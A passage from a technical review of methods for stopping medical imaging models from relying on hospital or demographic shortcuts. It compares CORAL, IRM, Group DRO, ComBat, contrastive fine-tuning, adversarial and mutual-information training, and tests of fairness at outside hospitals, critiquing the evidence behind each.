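But CORAL penalises differences between hospitals whether they come from dye or disease. A perfect feature would be 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one. If 30% of patients are ill at hospital A and 2% at hospital B, this feature has a mean of 0.30 at A and 0.02 at B, and a variance of 0.21 and 0.02. CORAL therefore penalises it, even though it is what the network should learn. The method is safe only if the disease is about equally common at every hospital, in which case recognising the hospital would do little to help the network predict the disease anyway.

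Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has a subtler aim. It looks for features from which one and the same last layer gives the best possible predictions at every hospital. A chest drain illustrates the idea. Suppose that 90% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung at one hospital and 60% at another. No single weight on the drain is best at both, so IRM discourages the network from using it. In practice, the penalty measures how much each hospital's loss would change if someone slightly rescaled the network's output:

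Penalty = sum over hospitals of (slope of that hospital's loss as the output is rescaled)²

In the two-hospital example, however, IRM fails. The empty model gives everyone at A a risk of 30% and everyone at B a risk of 2%. Both figures are correct on average, so rescaling them would not lower either hospital's loss, and the penalty is zero. A real sign of disease might appear in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones at both hospitals. Because prevalence differs, a patient with the sign would have a 77% chance of being ill at A and a 14% chance at B. No single rule based on the sign alone is best at both hospitals, so IRM penalises a model that uses only the sign. A network could avoid the penalty by combining the sign with the hospital, which is what the developer wanted to prevent.

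Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, describe a related difficulty. Hospitals may apply different criteria for the same diagnosis, so that two patients with identical lungs get different labels. The hospital then affects the label directly, and in general no features can meet IRM's condition. Their alternative gives each training hospital its own adjustment:

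Log-odds of disease = score from the image + hospital's adjustment

The adjustments are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and its width is estimated during training. At a new hospital the adjustment is unknown, so the model averages over its possible values. For a yes-or-no answer at a 50% threshold, this gives the same result as using the image score alone. The approach was more accurate than both standard training and IRM on four molecule-screening tasks. It is appealing for medical images because the adjustment, rather than the features, can account for differences in prevalence between hospitals. However, the features can still encode the hospital too.

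The third method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

Loss = largest of the groups' average errors

Everything depends on how the developer defines the groups. If each hospital is a group, the empty model's worst loss is 0.61, at hospital A, and no model that ignores the disease can do better. Nothing discourages the shortcut. The picture changes if the developer splits each hospital into ill and healthy patients:

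| Group | Loss of the empty model | Loss if everyone gets a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital A | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Ill, hospital B | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 0.02 | 0.69 |

The empty model now has a worst loss of 3.91, because it makes confident but wrong predictions for the ill patients at B. Less confident predictions would lower that loss, and detecting the disease would lower it further. But the group that determines the worst loss has only 20 patients, so a large network may memorise them instead.

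### Results at the fifth hospital

Koh and colleagues treated each hospital as one group. These are the average accuracies of ten runs on Camelyon17-WILDS, with the standard deviation between runs in the last column:

| Method | Internal test | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital | Spread at the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% | 6.4 |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% | 7.7 |
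| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% | 8.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% | 7.3 |

CORAL did worse than standard training at the fifth hospital, by well more than variation between runs would produce. IRM's shortfall is borderline, and Group DRO's could easily be due to chance. All three methods slightly outperformed standard training at the fourth hospital, so a developer who relied on those results would have chosen a method that did worse at the fifth.

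The team also used validation data from the fourth hospital to set the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties. For both methods, the weakest penalty tested performed best on that data.

Camelyon17-WILDS contains almost no hospital shortcut, so it is a poor test of whether these methods can remove one. The methods try to make a network treat its three training hospitals alike, but the network is then tested on a fourth and a fifth that it has never seen. Making three hospitals look the same does not guarantee that another will. Group DRO did much better on a different dataset from the same benchmark, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. It raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 56% to 70%. All the groups in that test had appeared in training, as they would if a developer wanted a model to serve every group of patients at its own hospitals.

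Later methods have scored higher on Camelyon17-WILDS. Pei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging*, use a second network to mark the parts of a patch that matter for the diagnosis. They then cover the rest with random noise:

Altered patch = original × mask + noise × (1 − mask)

The mask is close to 1 in regions the second network identifies as important and close to 0 elsewhere, so the main network learns not to rely on the background. The table shows accuracy at the fifth hospital for networks whose first stage of training used this method (CGP), an earlier method designed to make networks learn a wider variety of features (FeAT), or standard training. Each network then went through a second stage of training with IRM, Group DRO or one of two methods related to IRM.

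| Second stage | After standard training | After FeAT | After CGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 75.7% | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| IRMX | 73.5% | 76.9% | 80.7% |
| Group DRO | 76.1% | 80.4% | 81.9% |
| V-REx | 71.1% | 75.1% | 81.4% |

All the networks started from random weights, so pretraining on other images can't explain the gains. Some of the gains are still uncertain, because Pei and colleagues took the figures in the first two columns from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the experiments, and the difference between CGP and FeAT with Group DRO is within the variation between runs. Comparing results across papers is also risky. IRM scores 75.7% in the first column and 64.2% in the original benchmark, a bigger difference than the improvement reported for most new methods.

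It is unclear why noise in the background should help with staining, since the dye colours the tumour as much as the surrounding tissue. The mask might direct the network towards the shape of the nuclei, as Pei and colleagues believe based on heat maps, but heat maps can't show whether a network uses a nucleus's shape or its colour.

Standard training reached 82.9% at the fifth hospital after the team added one labelled slide, of that hospital's ten, to the training set. The best of these methods has done about as well. A hospital that can label a few of its own slides may therefore not need a special training method, although the result with the extra slide varied widely between runs.

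A high score from a pretrained model would be harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues set up a separate leaderboard for entries that use pretraining or colour-specific techniques, because such an entry could beat standard training without a method like IRM. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* raises the same question of how much of the performance gap between hospitals a better foundation model closes, and how much requires a method aimed at differences between hospitals. The fairest comparison uses the same pretrained model with and without that method.

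### Correcting features after training

Foundation models make such comparisons easy, since a developer can leave the model alone and correct its features afterwards. ComBat, which biologists originally devised to combine gene measurements from different laboratories, is the best-known way of doing this. For each feature, it assumes that

Feature = overall mean + effect of the disease + hospital's shift + hospital's spread × remaining variation

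ComBat estimates each hospital's shift and spread, pulling the estimates towards a common value so that a small hospital doesn't get an extreme correction. It then subtracts the shift and evens out the spread. Because the formula has a separate term for the disease, ComBat should avoid treating a difference in prevalence as a difference in equipment, as CORAL does. This only works if each hospital has both ill and healthy patients. If all the ill patients come from one hospital, no calculation can separate the effect of the disease from that hospital's shift. A new hospital must also supply a batch of images before ComBat can estimate its shift.

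Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* whether ComBat stops classifiers from using hospital signals. Like the PathoROB team, they progressively strengthened the association between hospital and diagnosis in the training set but not in the test set. They used whole slides from two hospitals at a time and set the association, measured by Cramér's V, at five evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1.

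They ran this test with six foundation models on four datasets, and with two ways of combining a slide's patches into one diagnosis. That makes 48 combinations, each of which they tested with and without ComBat. To summarise a combination in one number, they averaged the balanced accuracy over the range of V by measuring the area under the curve. With accuracies of 90, 88, 84, 76 and 50% at the five levels, for example,

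Score = ¼ × (½ × 90 + 88 + 84 + 76 + ½ × 50) = 79.5

Without ComBat, accuracy fell as V rose in every dataset, steeply for most models. The hospital signal in the patches therefore does reach the diagnosis of the whole slide. ComBat lowered the score in 34 of the 48 combinations, by an average of 0.63 points over all 48. The effect depended heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Task | Combinations that improved | Average change in score |
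|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | Tumour in lymph nodes | 9 of 12 | +1.6 |
| AI4SKIN | Benign or malignant skin tumour | 2 of 12 | −0.9 |
| TCGA-NSCLC | Subtype of lung cancer | 2 of 12 | −0.9 |
| TCGA-BRCA | Subtype of breast cancer | 1 of 12 | −2.3 |

The largest gain was 7.8 points and the largest loss was 8.5. The losses on breast cancer may be because the two hospitals had only 39 slides of the rarer subtype between them. With so few slides, ComBat could easily remove part of the disease signal as if it came from the hospital.

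A lower score does not necessarily mean that the classifier relied more on the hospital. The score mixes accuracy with robustness, so a classifier that ignored the hospital and got 79.5% at every level would tie with the one in the example. Carretero and colleagues recognise that ComBat could have made the classifiers less dependent on the hospital and still lowered their scores by removing signs of disease. For a developer, a correction that loses more accuracy than it saves isn't worth using in either case.

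The choice of foundation model affected the average score far more than the correction did. With the simpler way of combining patches and no ComBat, the average ranged from 67 for KAIKO to 85 for CONCH, a model trained on both images and text. Even switching between the two ways of combining patches changed the average by 1.2 points, about twice as much as ComBat did. This suggests that better pretraining closes much more of the gap than correcting the features does, though the study covers only two hospitals per dataset and only tasks with two possible answers.

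PathoROB's corrections look more successful. Kömen and colleagues found that choosing a more robust model and correcting its output considerably reduced the risk of errors caused by hospital signals. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, accuracy still dropped when Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation of the images with a ComBat-like batch correction of the features. BIFOLD stresses that the corrections are practical because none of them requires retraining the foundation model.

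In both studies, correction left some of the problem in place, but the studies differ on whether it helps overall. PathoROB's datasets contain many patches for every combination of hospital and tissue, which gives a correction method plenty of data, while Carretero's team had at most a few hundred slides. Carretero's team also left out stain normalisation to keep the hospitals' differences intact. A developer with a small dataset can probably expect results closer to those of Carretero's team.

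ComBat may also fail to remove the signal. *RiTex*, a 2026 paper on features that software calculates from scans, such as the texture of a tumour, compares ComBat with a newer method on 50 datasets by testing how well a classifier can identify each scan's batch after correction. The newer method left less batch signal than ComBat on 48 of the datasets, and the classifier's AUROC was 0.37 lower on average. Perfect removal would give an AUROC of about 0.5, so the classifier must still have identified batches quite well after ComBat. The newer method barely changed how well the features predicted disease. However, these results measure whether the features encode the batch, not whether a disease classifier uses it. A disease classifier more flexible than the one used in the test might also detect batch signal that the test missed.

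### Teaching a model that two scans show the same tissue

Fine-tuning goes further than correction because it changes the foundation model itself. The most direct way is to train the model to produce matching features for images of the same tissue made with different scanners and stains. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, released in November 2026, describes one such method, called SPECTRA.

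SPECTRA trains on the PLISM slides. Its developers used ten of the 13 stains and five of the seven scanners for training and kept the rest for testing. Each training step works like this:

1. Pick two combinations of scanner and stain, and the same 900 spots of tissue in both.
2. Take a patch from the first combination and compare its features with those of all 900 patches from the second.
3. Adjust the model so that the patch from the same spot becomes more similar and the other 899 become less similar.
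4. Repeat for every patch, in both directions.

The loss for one patch, leaving out some extra weights, is

Loss = −log [ exp(s_match / 0.07) / sum of exp(s / 0.07) over all candidates ]

where s is the similarity between two patches' features, with a maximum of 1. Suppose there were only three candidates, with similarities of 0.80 for the true match and 0.75 and 0.30 for the others. The loss would be 0.40. Raising the true match to 0.90 would cut it to 0.11. Dividing by 0.07 exaggerates small differences, so the model learns most from the near misses.

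The procedure removes the scanner signal by making the model choose among candidate patches that all share one scanner and one stain. Recognising either can't help the model find the right patch, so it has to use the tissue. The training needs no diagnoses and leaves the original weights unchanged, adding only small modules that amount to less than 5% of the model's size.

The developers applied SPECTRA to seven foundation models, and the robustness index rose in all of them, by between 0.048 and 0.366. In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues had reported similar gains from their own fine-tuning of ten models, whose average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Five models appear in both studies:

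| Model | Before | After SPECTRA | After Filiot and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Most models end up near 0.9 wherever they started, and the two methods give almost the same results. Since two teams reached the same level, neither result is likely to be a fluke. Phikon, the predecessor of Phikon-v2, is an exception, rising only from 0.48 to 0.63.

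Fine-tuning also reorganised the features. When Filiot's team again used an algorithm to group Camelyon patches by the similarity of their Phikon-v2 features, the groups' match with the hospitals had fallen from 0.46 to 0.01, and their match with tumour versus normal tissue had risen from zero to 0.67. The team had fine-tuned the model without data from any of the five hospitals, so it had not simply learned to ignore those particular laboratories.

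Filiot and colleagues also argue that corrections like ComBat fall short because correcting the final features can remove only part of the difference between scanners. When they plotted features of the same tissue from different scanners, the clouds of points had similar shapes and seemed only to have shifted, which suggests that subtracting the shift would be enough. But when they used features from successive layers to find the same tissue on another scanner, the fine-tuned model succeeded about eight layers earlier than the original and ended up more accurate. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because fine-tuning can change a model's deeper layers even if a good correction at the last layer would have worked almost as well.

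Other teams have tried related approaches with less detailed evidence. *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) trained a small add-on with strongly altered images instead of matched scans. The resulting models showed fewer signs of encoding the dataset, but the team says only that the features "may" be more robust. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) left the foundation model unchanged and trained an add-on adversarially, so that a second classifier could no longer tell the hospitals apart. Zhang reports that disease classification was as good as before or better.

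### What fine-tuning costs

SPECTRA's reported robustness gains are optimistic, as its developers acknowledge, because they used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. They checked the robustness index every 50 steps and always kept a version from between steps 100 and 200 of 500. The bias is probably small compared with a gain of 0.37, but it could matter for Virchow2, which gained only 0.048.

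Benchmarks that played no part in this choice are better evidence. Across 38 slide-level tasks from another collection, the average AUROC rose for every model, by 0.009–0.038. The models also became much better at finding the same spot of tissue under stains and scanners kept out of training. When the stain changed, they found it 88–93% of the time, up from 56–83%. This shows that the models can handle new stains and scanners. It doesn't show that they can handle new tissue, because the spots had appeared in training.

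Calibration got worse for four of the seven models, and for three of them the change was larger than the variation between training runs. A hospital would therefore have to recheck its threshold before switching to one of these models. Filiot and colleagues write that they observed no trade-off between robustness and performance, but in their own figures calibration error rose in five of the ten models and fell in the other five.

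SPECTRA also made the models worse at a task built from TCGA images. Accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. The drop may be desirable, because the institution predicts the type of cancer in TCGA, and a model that stops recognising institutions should lose some accuracy that came from this shortcut. But SPECTRA may also have removed real signs of disease. The differently stained PLISM slides are neighbouring slices, so training a model to treat them as identical may teach it to overlook fine detail. The developers say that their experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. A test set made up only of institutions that supplied no training slides could distinguish them, because recognising the institution would not help.

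It is hard to judge how far Filiot's method shares these weaknesses because the team has not disclosed the training images, the loss or how it chose when to stop training. The team has released two of its fine-tuned models, so other researchers can test those, but they can't apply the method to another model.

Neither team tested whether its models make fewer wrong diagnoses when the hospital predicts the disease in the training data, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Grisi and colleagues found that models with a higher robustness index lost less accuracy in that situation, but nobody had tuned those models to score well on the index. Fine-tuning might raise the index by changing which patches lie closest together, while leaving enough hospital signal for a classifier to detect. Both teams have released their fine-tuned models, so anyone could now test them the way Carretero and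 colleagues tested ComBat.

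## Can demographic signals be removed, and does fairness last in a new hospital?

Demographic signals are harder to remove than hospital signals in that they are partly anatomical, so they appear in images from every hospital. But developers often know each training patient's sex and age and can use these records to break the link between group and disease, which makes removal easier. Most of the methods resemble those for hospital signals, with the patient's group in place of the hospital.

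### Balancing the groups

The simplest method is resampling. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 X-rays, and sex predicts fluid around the lungs for 95% of them:

| | Fluid | No fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 475 | 25 |
| Women | 25 | 475 |

If the developer shows the network each of the 50 exceptions 19 times, all four cells count equally and sex no longer predicts fluid. As with balancing hospitals, this adds no new patients, so the training set still contains only 25 different women with fluid. Balancing the cells by discarding images from the large ones would leave only 100 images. Group DRO, described in the previous section, has the same aim.

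Resampling takes away the reward for using sex, but nothing in it stops the network from encoding sex.

### Hiding the group from a second classifier

Adversarial training attacks the encoding directly. The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). A second classifier tries to recognise the patient's group from the network's internal features, while the network tries to make that impossible:

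L = disease loss − λ × group loss

The shared layers and the disease output adjust their weights to lower L. The group classifier adjusts its weights to lower the group loss, which raises L. In practice, developers train all three parts at once and reverse the sign of the group classifier's correction before it reaches the shared layers.

The number λ sets how much weight hiding sex gets relative to predicting disease. If the second classifier gives the correct sex a probability of 0.9 for 90% of patients and 0.1 for the rest, its loss is 0.33, compared with 0.69 if it can only guess. With λ = 1, hiding sex completely therefore lowers L as long as it raises the disease loss by less than 0.37.

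Like CORAL, this can punish a network for detecting the disease. In CheXpert, 41% of White patients' images and 33% of Black patients' images show fluid around the lungs, so a feature that detected fluid perfectly would also separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.54. DANN has a reason to blur that feature. The class-conditional form, CDANN, avoids the problem by comparing only patients with the same diagnosis:

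L = disease loss − λ × (group loss among ill patients + group loss among healthy patients)

Among patients who all have fluid, a perfect fluid detector reveals nothing about race, so CDANN leaves it alone.

### Splitting the features in two

Disentanglement gives the group its own place in the network. The developer divides the features into two lists, z₁ for predicting the disease and z₂ for predicting the group, and penalises any information that they share:

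Loss = disease loss + group loss + λ × MI(z₁, z₂)

MI stands for mutual information, the average of log [p(z₁, z₂) / (p(z₁) p(z₂))]. It is zero if knowing one list doesn't help you predict the other. Developers can't calculate it exactly for a neural network's features, so they train a helper network to estimate it. The helper learns to tell whether a pair of lists came from the same patient or from two different patients. The better it does this, the more information the two lists must share.

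The penalty has the same weakness as DANN. In the 1,000 X-rays above, sex and fluid have mutual information of 0.49, out of a possible 0.69. A network that separated them perfectly would still incur the penalty, because sex and fluid are correlated in the training data. Resampling the data first removes this conflict, which suggests combining resampling with the penalty.

Müller and Berens tested such combinations in the experiment from the first section, where sex matched the presence of fluid in 95% of the CheXpert training images. The table shows AUROC on the ordinary test images and on images with the pattern reversed. The next column shows how often a nearest-neighbour classifier recovered sex from the features meant for disease, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

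| Method | Ordinary test | Reversed test | Sex recovered | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Resampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Adversarial and resampling | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |
| Mutual information and resampling | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 23 min |
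| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and resampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |

Distance correlation measures dependence with less computation and no helper network. It checks whether patients whose values are far apart in one list also tend to have values far apart in the other. It hardly helped on its own, but it matched the best results when combined with resampling.

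The second and third rows show that how easily sex can be recovered from a model doesn't determine how much the model relies on it. Sex was about equally easy to recover after resampling and adversarial training, but their AUROCs on the reversed test differ by 0.20. The mutual information method removed nearly all trace of sex, but for this shortcut it diagnosed no better than resampling, which made sex useless for prediction during training. Any difference between the two was within the variation between runs.

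A fourth measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), did badly, with an AUROC of 0.49 on the reversed test. Müller and Berens suspect that MMD is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem, judging by their formula, is that MMD is lowest when the two lists have the same distribution. This would be true of two identical copies, so MMD does not penalise sharing.

These networks had only four internal features, two for each list, so they had little room to store hidden information about sex. Removing such information from a network with 1,024 features might be much harder. The 95% link is also extreme, though it resembles the COVID-19 collections in which nearly all infected patients came from one source. On CheXpert, several methods helped even when the link was 70–85%. In the study's other two datasets, of handwritten digits and eye scans, clear gains appeared only at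 about 90% or more.

### Two shortcuts at once

Real datasets contain more than one shortcut, and a network prevented from using one may rely on another. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, extended the mutual-information method to several attributes by stacking their features into one list. They trained on 4,126 CheXpert images in which sex and age group each matched the label for fluid around the lungs about 90% of the time. The table gives accuracy on three kinds of test set.

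| Method | Same links as in training | Links reversed | No links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83% | 43% | 64% |
| Mutual information, one attribute | 87% | 51% | 71% |
| Resampling | 78% | 70% | 76% |
| MIMM-X | 86% | 70% | 77% |

A network with only one attribute removed performed close to chance when the links between the attributes and the disease were reversed, so a developer who corrects for sex alone can't assume that the network has learned to recognize the disease. MIMM-X and resampling tied on the two tests that lacked the training pattern.

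In a second experiment, networks classified brain scans as coming from younger or older people, with sex and the source of the scan as shortcuts. Accuracy on the reversed test was 27% with standard training, 82% with resampling and 83% with MIMM-X. Fay and colleagues stress that MIMM-X's accuracy barely changed between tests, but it was less accurate than resampling (83% against 87%) when the test data had no links between age and the shortcuts.

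They also object that resampling takes more computing because it more than tripled the training set. But Müller and Berens found that resampling took less time than standard training on CheXpert, because the network needed fewer passes through the data. The stronger objection is that researchers must know the shortcuts in advance to use either method.

### Distorting the images

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried a method that needs no demographic records. They randomly rotated X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and bent them with a fisheye effect, hoping to disrupt demographic cues more than signs of disease. They used 194,359 MIMIC-CXR images and ten labels.

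The table shows how well dedicated networks recognised each attribute, and how much the disease network's error rate differed between groups on average, before and after the training images were distorted. The recognition figures for race are for Black patients, and those for age are for patients under 40.

| Attribute | AUROC for recognising it | Disparity in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.954 → 0.826 | 5.5 → 5.2 points |
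| Age | 0.965 → 0.843 | 20.8 → 17.9 points |
| Sex | 0.992 → 0.986 | 2.7 → 2.1 points |

Wang and colleagues report these changes in disparity as reductions of 5%, 14% and 22%. The changes are small in percentage points, and the confidence intervals before and after distortion overlap almost completely. For race, the interval was 1.0 to 10.0 points before distortion and 0.7 to 9.7 after. Some other disparities grew, including the difference in AUROC between age groups, which rose from 0.114 to 0.125. The average AUROC for disease fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

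The results also fit the proposed explanation poorly. If distortion makes a model fairer by hiding the patient's group, disparity should shrink most for the attributes whose recognition drops most. But the largest relative reduction in disparity was for sex, which the networks still recognised almost as well as before. Distortion may instead protect against overfitting in general.

One version of the method would suit a hospital that can't retrain the model it uses. The hospital makes 12 distorted copies of each X-ray, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. In the team's test, this lowered the race disparity in error rate from 5.5 to 4.7 points. It also raised the disparity in precision (the share of flagged patients who are ill) from 4.4 to 6.0 points, so the hospital would need to check both disparities. On brain scans for Alzheimer's disease the reductions were much larger,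 but the whole dataset had only 272 patients.

### Retraining only the last layer

When an attribute matches the diagnosis perfectly in the training data, resampling has no exceptions to repeat. Jabbour and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, got round this by learning features from a different disease. They wanted to detect heart failure in patients admitted to hospital with acute respiratory failure, and proceeded in three steps:

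1. Train a network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then on pneumonia in the hospital's own patients, where pneumonia is not linked to the attribute.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Train the last layer, with its 1,024 weights, to detect heart failure on the skewed data.

The idea is that a network which had no reason to rely on age for pneumonia will offer few features for age, and that a single layer is too simple to construct a shortcut from what remains. A doctor likewise looks for fluid in the lungs when considering either disease. The team tested the method on 111 patients among whom the attribute did not predict heart failure:

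| Attribute that matched heart failure in training | Standard training | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Age (63 or over) | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Body-mass index (30 or over) | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.86 |

The gains are large, even allowing for the small test set, but freezing the layers was only part of the cause. A network pretrained on the public X-rays and then retrained in every layer on the skewed data already reached 0.71 for sex and 0.81 for pacemakers.

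The new method also left much of the shortcut in place. Jabbour and colleagues measured how well the heart failure score separated the sexes. Without the shortcut, the AUROC in this test set should be 0.5, but it was 0.92 after standard training and 0.84 with the new method. The corrected model's score still separated the sexes better than it detected heart failure.

To compare the method with training on sound data, the team created an artificial shortcut by blurring the images slightly, by an amount that depended on the diagnosis. For the shortcut that was easiest to see, the AUROC for heart failure was 0.53 after standard training, 0.69 with the new method and 0.82 when the blur was unrelated to the diagnosis. The method still worked when pneumonia was weakly linked to the blur, but it did little better than standard training when the link was strong. It therefore depends on finding a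 related disease that does not share the shortcut.

### What 3,456 models showed inside the hospital

In all these experiments, the researchers built the shortcut into the data or tested mainly at the original hospitals. A broader test, on real data and at other hospitals, comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or "no finding". For each of these four labels, they considered four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 combinations of settings and three random seeds:

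4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 models

The six methods were standard training, resampling, Group DRO, DANN, CDANN and a method that averages the network's weights during training. The team compared underdiagnosis between two groups at a time, such as Black and White patients, or patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. With standard training, the age gaps reached 30 percentage points.

Models that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps:

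| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

This resembles shortcut testing but is weaker evidence that the models use demographic signals. The models differed in settings such as the learning rate, which can change how well a network learns overall. A poorly trained network may encode age weakly and also have a small fairness gap because it misses disease in everyone. Yang and colleagues excluded models with an AUROC below 0.7, which removes only the worst of these. The reported correlations and P values also imply that each correlation rests on roughly 25 to 35 models, all trained on the same patients, rather than the full 3,456.

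They also rebalanced the test patients by age, race and disease prevalence, as Glocker and colleagues had done. This shrank some gaps, including the race gap for "no finding", but significant gaps remained elsewhere. Differences in who was in the test set therefore explain only part of the gaps.

The correction methods worked well on held-out MIMIC-CXR patients. For an enlarged heart, standard training produced a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults, which Group DRO and DANN could close with a similar AUROC. The same approach worked for retinal damage from diabetes and other causes in a collection of 6,800 eye photographs, where the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80 had been 43 points.

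The correction has drawbacks that AUROC does not measure. For "no finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. A score of 30% from a fairer model was therefore more likely to mean different risks for a young patient and an old one. The fairer models also had lower F1 scores. The next section explains the mathematical reason for the conflict between fairness and calibration.

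### What happened at other hospitals

The team then tested the models on five outside datasets: CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, PadChest, VinDr from Hanoi, and SIIM, a set of X-rays labelled for collapsed lung. Models with a higher AUROC at the original hospital also tended to have a higher one elsewhere, but their fairness elsewhere was much less predictable.

Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation between internal and external fairness, so choosing a fairer model in Boston tended to mean choosing a less fair one elsewhere. Three more had a positive correlation below 0.5. In the other eight, fairness carried over reasonably well. The correlations ranged from −0.50, for collapsed lung with sex and race as the attribute, to 0.98, for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute.

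To see where an external gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into parts. For a difference between women and men,

External gap = internal gap + change in women's rate − change in men's rate

One standard-trained model went in the opposite direction, from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR. At Stanford, it wrongly gave "no finding" to ill women and ill men at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men:

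0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points

Nearly all of the external gap came from the move, which an internal fairness check could not have revealed. The model's performance fell for everyone, but much more for women. If the internal gap had been 3 points in the other direction, the same changes would have made the model look fair in Boston. Internal and external fairness can therefore differ even when the model stays the same.

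The sum shows which group lost more, but not why. A shortcut may have stopped working in Boston, and differences between the two hospitals could also explain this. "No finding" accounts for 10% of the images in CheXpert and 40% in MIMIC-CXR, so the hospitals differ greatly in their patients, their labelling or both.

### Choosing a model for a hospital you haven't seen

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways to choose a model using only internal data. They first discarded models with a clearly lower AUROC, then measured how much larger each chosen model's fairness gap was on external data than the fairest available model's.

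Picking the model that encoded the least about the attribute led to smaller external gaps, on average, than picking the one with the smallest internal gap. Among the six training methods, DANN had the smallest average external gap. This makes sense if a model's use of age can cancel out another error at one hospital and add to it at the next, because a model that can't recognise age can't do either.

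The P values for these results, 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ for choosing by encoding instead of by internal gap and 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN over standard training, make the evidence look stronger than it is. The team drew 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which are random redraws of the same data, and applied a rank test that treats each resample's average as a separate observation. More resamples can therefore shrink the P value without adding any patients. If one method came out ahead in every resample, 100 resamples would give a P value of about 10⁻³⁴ and 1,000 would give one below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

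How well these results support a claim about new hospitals depends on the number of independent hospitals, which is small. The averages cover 42 combinations of collection, label and attribute, but these come from five collections in four places, because ChestX-ray14 and SIIM both come from Bethesda. Even if DANN had won in all four places, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of that happening if the two methods were equally good. The direction of the result is credible, but it is far less certain than the P values suggest.

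The evidence on race is even more limited. Only MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford, record it, and every external result on race comes from Stanford. The study therefore cannot show whether a model that treats Black and White patients equally in Boston would do so anywhere except Stanford. CheXpert also supplies 16 of the 42 combinations, more than any other collection.

### Later evidence

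No later study has repeated this comparison with a new set of hospitals. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* reached the same conclusions, but it is an earlier paper with nearly the same design, so it is not an independent replication.

Some newer work also found that fairness holds up poorly on data from new sources. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) tested prompt learning, in which developers leave a pretrained model unchanged and train only a small set of additional inputs. Fairness was unstable on X-rays and skin images from new sources for the five methods that adapted only the image side, and none of these methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.76 on the new X-rays.

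*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports more hopeful results. It replaced a network's last layer with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and used active learning, in which the model's results guide the choice of further training cases. Together, these changes reduced differences by sex, age and race more than any other approach the study tried, in both internal and external tests. Like the method of Jabbour and colleagues, this leaves most of the network unchanged. But the study used only CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, datasets from the same two hospitals on which all of Yang's results for race depend.

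*AdFair-CLIP* (2025) applied adversarial training to models that learn from X-rays and text, and reports that both fairness and diagnosis improved. Applying it to images and text together worked better than applying it to images alone. This suggests that a model can pick up demographic information from the pairing of image and report even when the report does not mention the patient's group.

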